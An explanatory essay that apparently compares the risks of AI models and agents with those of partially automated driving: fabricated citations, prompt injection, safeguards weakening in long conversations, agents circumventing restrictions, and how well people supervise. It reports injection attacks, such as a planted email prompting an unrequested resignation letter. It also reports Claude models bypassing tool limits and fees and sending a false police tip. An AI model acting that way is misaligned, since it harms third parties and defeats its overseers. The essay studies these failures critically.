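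Some of the remaining cases involve experienced professionals. In November 2026 two High Court judges in England criticised a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a case that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone in that position may not have intended to use a chatbot. Fabrications also affect people who never chose to use the product. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that they waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may harm the reputation of judges to whom bogus opinions are attributed, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

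Science gives a better measure of scale, because a program can check whether a cited paper exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. The number of non-existent references rose sharply after researchers began using language models, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. That is about one in 750 of all the references audited, and the rate for 2025 alone must be higher because the audit also covers earlier papers. Archive moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Most scientific papers have no equivalent of the opposing side in a court case, which has a reason to look up each citation.

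### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the user wants summarised as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give some of them more authority, but the model only learns a tendency to follow those labels, and nothing in its design enforces them. Anyone who can get text into the model's input can therefore try to pass it off as an instruction. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-built database receives a customer's name separately from its commands, so it treats even a name that reads like a command as data.

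The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not expect prompt injection to have a complete fix like the one databases have for injection attacks. It has urged organisations to focus on making prompt injections less likely and less damaging, Particle News reported.

OpenAI came to a similar view after releasing ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after the October 2025 launch, security researchers showed that planted text could manipulate the agent. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. It also acknowledged that the agent "expands the security threat surface". An agent that reads email, shared documents and any website can encounter hostile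 text almost anywhere, and it can do most of what its user can do in a browser.

OpenAI's main technical defence is a second model that it trains to attack the agent. The attacking model tests a draft attack in a simulator and uses the agent's simulated response to revise it. OpenAI lets the attacking model read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot do. When it finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent to resist that attack and adjusts the monitoring around the agent. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. After an update, the agent detected the planted text and warned the user.

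This is serious work, but OpenAI published no failure rate from before or after the update. Even a low rate would be less reassuring here than for fabrication, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

OpenAI asks users to reduce some of the remaining risk themselves by keeping the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, giving it narrow instructions, and reading its confirmation requests carefully before approving a purchase or an email. Anthropic gave similar advice about a Claude feature that can create files and reach the internet. It told users to watch Claude at work and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, as quoted in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. This is harder than checking a citation because users may never see the planted text. They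 may see only what the agent does next, and by then it may already have sent the data out.

The weakness remained in 2026. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a researcher took control of Anthropic's programming agent after asking it to summarise a web page. The agent was in Auto Mode, which Anthropic had made the default in mid-August and which lets the agent choose and run tools without asking permission. TNW noted that each step was defensible on its own, but "nobody approved the chain." In June, OpenAI had added a "lockdown mode" to ChatGPT to counter the same class of attack.

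These examples are demonstrations by researchers and had no victims, so they show that the weakness recurred but not that it repeatedly harmed anyone. Nobody has a count of real victims comparable to Charlotin's list of court decisions, and a person whose agent leaked a file might never find out.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. Early on, the developer's instructions make up much of that text. After several hundred messages, nearly all of it is the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, and a model tends to keep responding the way it has been. Safety training that relies mainly on short exchanges may not prepare it for such long conversations.

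OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

OpenAI has since added parental controls and begun sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they reply. In October 2025 it reported that its updated GPT-5 model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That is a good result on a hard test, but OpenAI wrote the test, set the standard for a good answer and did the grading. A failure rate of up to 5% is also not small in conversations about suicide. Because the test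 used unusually difficult conversations, its result doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

There is less evidence of harm after the acknowledgement than there is for fabrication. Families have sued OpenAI over long conversations with ChatGPT, but the first lawsuits concern events before August 2025.

A lawyer checking a citation or a programmer using an agent has some chance of catching the model's failure, but a person in distress who has spent hours talking to a chatbot they have come to trust has very little. The developer's software is best placed to catch it, because it can measure the length of the conversation and check each new reply without being influenced by the earlier ones.

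### Agents that work around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models taking actions on real websites that nobody had requested. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data protected by a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-reading tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee in one case and sent a false tip to a police department in another.

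Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", where a model that cannot finish the task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Training probably contributes. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and the reward usually depends on finishing the task. An agent that gets past an obstacle then scores higher than one that stops and reports it, just as a guess scores higher than "I don't know".

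Anthropic said that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic called that earlier behaviour misaligned but "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are consistent with this, because Anthropic has found nothing as severe outside the tests, but they show a milder form of the same tendency in routine work. Claude was searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms and collecting information, according to PyTorchKR's summary in Korean (2026).

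Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several safeguards, including a classifier, a program that checks whether an agent is trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says that its newer tools blocked every case in the October report, but it already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools work reliably.

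Some of the burden falls on whoever writes the instructions. PyTorchKR reported that Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day. The owners of the websites have no say in the instructions and no way to prepare.

Anthropic's safety test results have improved a great deal. Developers report such results in a system card published with each major model. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* collects figures from the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one test of reckless behaviour, the model failed 0.8% of the time, against 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. On a harder test, in which the testers wrote the opening of the model's turn, it still took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. In monitoring, the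 company found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs).

The last of those figures, 0.01%, is a share of all completions, including the many in which nothing stood in the model's way. It is closer to a rate per mile than to the share of stopped cars that a system fails to brake for. To judge the weakness, a customer would want to know how often an agent goes around a restriction when it meets one. Neither the 0.01% figure nor the October report gives that rate. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

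The more serious incidents also happened despite a low test score. Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, produced some of the behaviour that Anthropic assessed in September. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Those tests ran without the model's normal cyber safeguards, so they are a poor guide to what a paying customer would see but better evidence of how the model behaves without external restraints.

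It is also unclear whether any of this happened again after Anthropic acknowledged it. Most of the October cases came from a review that began in July and covered old transcripts, so the company may have been learning more about the same period.

### Are developers normalising deviance?

Rehberger warns of "the gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs" (LLM stands for large language model). Companies let agents act on output they should treat as untrusted, and usually nothing goes wrong. Over time they become less careful or drop human oversight, because "it worked last time."

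An obvious objection is that this description does not fit companies that publish their models' weaknesses, pay for fixes and reduce failure rates. NASA's managers launched Challenger with a flaw the public had never heard of, whereas OpenAI has published its opinion that prompt injection will never fully go away.

Publication is the weakest part of the reply, because people can get used to a published weakness. Rehberger already accepts that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge these vulnerabilities, and blames competition for their decision to deploy anyway, according to a daily.dev summary of the essay. Openness within NASA did not stop its engineers from coming to accept the damaged O-rings.

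The fixes are better evidence against Rehberger. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have released some models to selected partners first, slowed some releases or paused some training. Anthropic also cut off internet access in its internal evaluations, which made them less realistic. A company that had come to regard the behaviour as normal would probably not have taken these steps. But Axios added that "neither is stopping", and the internet ban doesn't cover the agents that Anthropic's customers run.

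Failure rates have also fallen, by a factor of about 30 on the test of reckless behaviour. Whether harm falls too depends on how many risky tasks agents take on. If they fail a thirtieth as often but take on fifty times as many, the number of failures will rise. The rate also doesn't measure oversight, which is where Rehberger expects the drift.

The change to Claude Code fits Rehberger's prediction well. Anthropic's agent used to ask before many actions, and by default it no longer does, although prompt injection remains unsolved. There is a reasonable case for the change if people approve almost everything without reading it, because the prompts then protect nobody. But the replacement safeguard needs its own evidence, and "fewer complaints so far" would be the kind of evidence Rehberger warns about. Atlas fits less well, because OpenAI designed it to ask before sending an email or completing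 a purchase.

Rehberger is therefore most persuasive about agents, where companies are handing over more authority before they know how often the agents will misuse it. He is less persuasive about fabrication, because developers have told users about it for years, the court cases are declining, and the remaining trouble comes largely from people who don't check. A company could answer him on agents by setting a limit in advance, such as a rate of successful injections above which it would withdraw the feature. In its post on Atlas, OpenAI promises continual improvement but sets no such limit.

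### Which weaknesses resemble a perception limit?

Engineers could specify what triggered the car failures, such as a stationary vehicle ahead at highway speed or the sun low in front of the camera. When the trigger is known, the maker can test for the failure, restrict the product, or warn the driver about that specific situation.

The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is the closest parallel to Ford's case, because the developer can measure a conversation's length while the product is in use. Tesla has struggled to do the same with glare. The software can count the messages, and at a chosen length the developer could start a new conversation, add a check or pass the conversation to another model. However, there is no sharp threshold like Ford's, and the subject of the conversation matters as well as its length.

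The conditions that trigger fabrication are less well defined. Requests for rare and specific details, such as a citation, a date or a quotation, are more likely to produce fabrications than requests to rewrite a paragraph, and users can learn to be suspicious of them. But users can't see which details the model lacks, because an invented detail looks just like a real one. The nearest equivalent in a car is a camera that has lost its view of the road without alerting the driver.

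An agent that works around a restriction also has a recognisable trigger, such as blocked access, a fee or a refused request. But it has usually perceived the obstacle, so it is more like Ford's cruise control, which doesn't slow for a stopped car even if the sensors have detected it. Ford's engineers wrote that rule and could state it exactly, whereas nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule telling Claude to avoid a database fee. Engineers can test how a model behaves when a task is blocked, but they can't list in advance every workaround a capable model might find.

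Prompt injection is the weakness least like a perception limit. An agent is exposed whenever it reads text from outside, but the trigger is hard to predict because an attacker designs it to get past the latest defence and will change it when the defence improves. A carmaker that has tested enough sunsets can estimate how its cars will cope with the next one, because low sun does not adapt to better cameras. A developer learns much less about the next attacker from blocking a thousand injections. ISO 21448, the carmakers' own standard for known limitations, excludes deliberate abuse.

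## Can people supervise a system that is usually right?

Developers can't foresee every planted instruction or workaround, so, like carmakers, they rely on a person to catch what goes wrong. People can supervise an automated system, but they tend to do it less well as the system improves. Researchers have studied this for longer in drivers than in AI users, but one large test of AI users had a worse result than the driving experiments. In that test, professional testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

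### Why people check less

The longer people watch for a rare event, the worse they become at noticing it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research on this by Norman Mackworth and others, along with studies in which people could not sustain attention effectively for hours at a time. A break may help with this kind of lapse.

Breaks help less with automation complacency, which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied in people working with highly reliable systems. A complacent supervisor may be wide awake but expects the system to be right. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and beginners become complacent. The article also cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still caught fewer errors than people doing the task by hand.

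Complacency is partly reasonable, because someone who has seen a system succeed a thousand times has good evidence that it will succeed again, and checking takes effort. But a thousand miles driven behind moving traffic provide very little evidence of how a car will respond to a stopped vehicle.

A driver who notices the problem still has to take over. After supervising for a while, people lose track of the traffic and of what their car is doing, and *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that an emergency may not leave them time to catch up. Their steering can suffer too, because drivers normally use their eyes to guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks that link. In an experiment cited in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead but drove less steadily after taking over. Over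 time, people also lose skills they no longer practise, and the Communications of the ACM article adds that newcomers may never acquire them.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* gave this problem its usual name. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe how it applies to cars: as the automation improves, drivers become less attentive and less able to resume control.

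### How much a more reliable system gains

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures. Harm then occurs once in 10,000 uses. The table shows what happens if the system improves and the supervisor relaxes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Failures per 100,000 uses | Share missed | Harm per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 10% | 10 |
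| Ten times as reliable, same checking | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Ten times as reliable, weaker checking | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Five times as reliable, weaker checking | 20 | 60% | 12 |

Cutting failures tenfold cuts harm by 90% if the supervisor keeps catching the same share of them, but by only 40% if the supervisor starts missing 60% of them. In the last row, the system fails a fifth as often as before but does 20% more harm.

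Harm falls as long as the miss rate, the share of failures the supervisor doesn't catch, grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks. Complacency can therefore cancel much of an improvement without making the supervised system more dangerous. For example, if a supervisor misses 10% of failures, the miss rate can grow at most tenfold, so cutting the failure rate by more than a factor of ten reduces harm even if the supervisor stops looking altogether.

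A maker that tests only its own system would see failures fall by 90% and might expect harm to fall by as much. It also has to test the people supervising the system to find out how often they miss its failures.

### Drivers who looked at an obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing driving automation, on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Each spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another car almost perfectly at up to 43 mph. The car ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary object about three seconds away, much as in Culver City and the two Ford crashes. The object was either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

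In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise but gave them no reminders, and the car braked for the object by itself. More than a third of these drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once. One was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Reminders when they looked away too much kept these drivers' eyes on the road for most of the drive. Even so, Victor and colleagues found that 21 of the 76, or 28%, hit the object.

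Instruction didn't solve the problem either. Sixty of the 76 drivers were told during half an hour of training that the car would not detect obstacles in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of those 60 (27%) crashed, as did five of the 16 (31%) who had only read a two-page manual.

All five of those drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Among the 60 with training, looking away did make some difference. About 38% of those who crashed glanced away in that time, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. But most of the drivers who crashed didn't glance away during those seconds, so looking away can't be the main explanation for the crashes.

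In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. The drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every step, and some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. In interviews after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

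Pipkorn and colleagues also found that all the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had hit the inflatable car had a reason to say they had trusted the automation.

The 28% figure is a poor estimate for real roads. The drivers worked for the carmaker, knew they were in a study and had staff in the car. Some thought hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. None of the experiments included people driving without automation, so it's unclear how many would have crashed without it. The evidence about reminders is stronger. They can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but a driver looking at a stopped car may still be waiting for the automation to brake.

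### What drivers learn from reminders

Drivers also learn what a monitoring system allows. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded people driving on real roads for about a month each (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

In one study, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

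In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't applying enough force.

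Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of reminders that escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%. Drivers took both hands off the wheel and looked away more often in the seconds around each alert, because they had learned how much time they had before the next alarm. They had become better at answering alerts but not at supervising the car, so the fall in escalations alone would wrongly suggest that they were more attentive.

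The sample was small, and IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Short lapses are less dangerous than long ones, but if they become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may not help much.

### What Ford's camera counted as attention

Ford's hands-free system tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column, which gives more direct evidence of attention than measuring turning force on the wheel. It warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a glance back as short as 0.2 seconds usually resets the timer.

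In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, according to the NTSB, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. These glances were too short for him to recognise the stopped Honda as a hazard, but each one reset the alert timer, so he got no alert. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

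Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for the whole trip without hearing a warning. They would be looking away 96% of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel about 526 feet each time the driver looked away.

The driver had received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, so the system detected his longer lapses. But he soon looked away again, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds not watching the road. Ford's rule applied to each lapse separately, regardless of the total time he spent looking away.

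The Philadelphia crash showed a different weakness in the system. It recorded that driver as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds, but its one photograph showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had a man in the same position in another Mach-E look at a phone held there. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

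The NTSB concluded that the driver could have used her phone in this way without getting an alert. The test doesn't prove that she was looking at the phone just before the crash. She was also drunk, and Ford had designed the system to detect only distraction.

Ford's driver monitoring was good by the standards of the time. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes tests in which engineers blocked the camera, hid the driver's face and put a phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands. None of the 14 systems met every monitoring requirement, but Ford's came very close.

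Even a well-trained supervisor may not have enough time to correct a system's mistake. Raffi Krikorian trained safety drivers to take over when the system failed, back when he ran Uber's self-driving car division. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* reports that he crashed into a concrete wall while supervising Tesla's Full Self-Driving on a residential street. His hands were already on the wheel, and he took over when the car began to jerk in a turn, but he couldn't recover in time.

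One crash doesn't show that expertise is useless, and Krikorian at least reacted, unlike some of the Volvo drivers. According to Electrek, drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally. The Ford driver in Philadelphia had about five seconds to see the stopped Elantra, so even a sober driver who had stopped paying attention might have been too late.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's programming agent, by default, asked for approval before it wrote a file or ran a command. The agent waits for an answer, so the user can take as long as they want to decide, whereas a driver has to decide while the car keeps moving.

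Most users don't seem to use the time a permission prompt gives them to review a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure proves carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

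Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, human review would prevent fewer than one in seven of the harmful actions an agent proposed.

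Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but so may the fact that people who approve quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Like the drivers in Sweden, they had probably come to expect that nothing was wrong.

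The testers worked in a test environment, so unlike ordinary users they weren't putting their own files at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it wanted to replace the prompts and customers get more done without them. Still, the catch rate was so low that even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would have approved more than half of them.

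The replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action. It allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's working environment. Anthropic found that it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and that its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Adding human review to the classifier would also have helped little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. People might do better if the classifier sent them only the few cases it was unsure about, but this test didn't measure that.

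Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Because all the sessions had been flagged, the percentages also don't describe ordinary use.

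Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. In tests by an outside company, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The company repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times, so the tests covered far fewer than 720 kinds of attack. Auto mode also did not stop the later hijacking of Claude Code through a web page.

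Willison described an attack that might fool any reviewer. A software package tells the agent to download files before running its tests, and the download tool steals data. The command looks routine to a person and a classifier because the harm is in what it fetches. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage.

### Letting an agent run

Before Anthropic changed the default, many users had already stopped reviewing each action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given standing approval to some commands, and most of those approvals allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

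Users gradually become more likely to let Claude Code approve all of its own actions as they gain experience with it. New users do so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's account of Anthropic's research. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the research in question, interprets the trend as a steady accumulation of trust. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit themselves.

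Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes them as letting Claude work and intervening when needed. This could be a sensible way to supervise, because it saves attention for the moments that matter. But users who are no longer asked for approval have to interrupt to correct anything, even wording or layout, so the interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions they catch.

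Watching an agent for a long time resembles Level 2 driving more than answering its prompts does. The user has to notice a rare problem without being asked a question, and the agent keeps working while they figure out what it is doing. Anthropic found that the longest periods of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. These are extreme cases, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But one Volvo employee fell asleep during test drives that were shorter than 45 minutes.

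Auto mode reduces the need to watch, but people still have to supervise. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who has let the software approve everything for months must then recognise which change is high-stakes and remember how to review it. Bainbridge described this problem, in which automation takes over the routine work and leaves the person with the hardest part and less practice.

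The evidence also comes from a narrower group of people than auto mode will affect. Anthropic said in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, but the published test results are only for Claude Code.

### When AI users can check better than drivers

Checking a piece of text is much easier than watching an AI agent or a road, because the reader can stop and come back to it, and an error does no harm until someone relies on it. A lawyer can also look up a citation in a legal database that is independent of the model. A driver has no independent record of the road ahead to consult and has to act within seconds.

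Programmers can check in a similar way, by running code against tests, inspecting the changes and restoring an earlier version if something breaks. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from people checking the work themselves to evidence that the agent can supply, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps to reproduce a result. A good test is as thorough on its thousandth run as on its first. But an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each, so a passing test is better evidence if a person or a separate program wrote it.

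People also seem to engage more when the question is worth thinking about. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste, so we can't conclude that people catch 39% of bad plans. But a plan describes the agent's intended work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted, and they read one plan instead of the dozens of commands they might otherwise see.

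Some cars apply a similar idea by letting the driver adjust the steering without turning the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares these systems with ones that stop keeping the car in its lane when the driver steers. Sharing the work may give drivers a reason to stay involved, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. BlueCruise stays on when the driver steers, and neither Ford driver steered before the crash.

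People don't always check, even when they have time, as the invented citations in court filings and scientific papers show. This is partly because there is so much to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer gets 200 permission prompts a day and needs 30 seconds to read each one properly, which takes 100 minutes in total. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the programmer will read for more than eight hours, on average, for each dangerous command. Even a conscientious person might start clicking "yes" under those conditions. Showing fewer, more important prompts would help more than telling people to concentrate.

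An agent that acts quickly can take away the user's chance to check its work first, even when there is little to read. A user can check a draft email before sending it, but if the agent sends the email itself, the first chance to check may come after the damage. The same is true when the agent makes a payment or deletes a database that has no backup. The developer can restore the chance to check by making the agent pause before such actions, provided that it doesn't also pause before hundreds of harmless ones.

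Expertise matters because people often ask a model for help with something they don't know how to do. A lawyer can judge whether a case supports an argument, but a person representing themselves may not know how to find the case. Someone who can't read a command can't meaningfully review it, however long the agent waits for approval. They may be able to judge the finished product, but an app can work as expected while exposing its users' passwords.

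An experienced programmer who asks an AI for a small change, has already written the tests and can undo the result is in a far better position to supervise than any Level 2 driver. A beginner who gives an agent access to their email and leaves it running lacks this advantage, because they may not recognise a dangerous action even if they are watching.

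## Do warnings and usage policies move responsibility to the user?

Warnings and usage policies can move some of the legal blame to the user, but in the most fully argued case so far, a jury still assigned a third of the blame to the maker. A warning can inform people about a danger, change how they act, or give the maker a defence in court. A notice that nobody reads doesn't make anyone safer, but it may still work as a defence.

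In Florida, a person who never read a warning generally can't blame an injury on its wording, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A carmaker can therefore have a stronger defense against a driver who never read the manual than against one who read and misunderstood it.

### Tesla's manual and Tesla's advertising

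Tesla's manual for the 2019 Model S was more specific than Ford's for the Mach-E. Tesla warned that the cruise control might not brake, especially above 50 mph, when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way and revealed a stationary one, as had happened in Culver City. It also told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. But drivers had to find these warnings on the car's touchscreen, and the car still let them turn on Autopilot on other roads.

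Tesla's advertising gave a different impression from its manual. In one video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. In 2017 Elon Musk said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. The court also noted that, in Tesla's surveys, a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. Tesla therefore had evidence that the name misled some people about the limits described in the manual.

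Buyers see a product's name in every advertisement and each time they use the feature, but may never open the manual. Tesla has added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, which puts the most important limit where drivers will see it. But "Full Self-Driving" still suggests that the car doesn't need supervision.

### What AI companies forbid and what they promote

AI companies put a short notice near the chat box and the details in their terms. OpenAI told users in its 2025 terms of use not to rely on ChatGPT's answers "as a substitute for professional advice". Its October 2025 usage policies forbade "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic told users in its 2025 consumer terms not to rely on Claude's output or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy".

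The companies also promote some of the uses they warn about. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as its best yet for health questions but added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. A year later, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so the agent now takes many actions before the user can confirm them.

OpenAI's position on health is defensible, because understanding a test result before an appointment is different from choosing a treatment. But people without a doctor to ask may ask ChatGPT about both, and it will usually answer. Tesla similarly told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways but let them use it elsewhere.

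Usage policies are more useful between companies. A business building a medical product on another company's model can have a lawyer read the policy and hire a clinician to review the answers. The model's developer can also end the business's access if it ignores the rules. A person who types a question into a chatbot is much less likely to have read the policy.

### Do people act on disclaimers?

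Experiments suggest that a general disclaimer makes people trust a model less, without making them much better at telling which answers to trust. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a model's advice and answer again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw the model's uncertainty highlighted or had to work out its answer for themselves. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice.

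A warning about a particular answer may work better than a general one. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, some with help from an imitation AI search engine. When the engine began uncertain answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. This kind of warning depends on the model expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and fabricated citations often come with no sign of doubt.

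Warnings inside medical answers have become rare. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) tested successive models on medical questions and images. Models from 2022 included a medical disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to written questions, compared with 0.97% for models from 2025. For medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The decline in disclaimers could be reasonable if the answers improved, since users soon skip a disclaimer attached to every answer. The study counted disclaimers and did not measure harm to patients, and all its models are now old. But the decline weakens the defence that users were warned. If the answer no longer includes a warning, the company has to rely on a notice elsewhere on the screen or on terms the user accepted months earlier.

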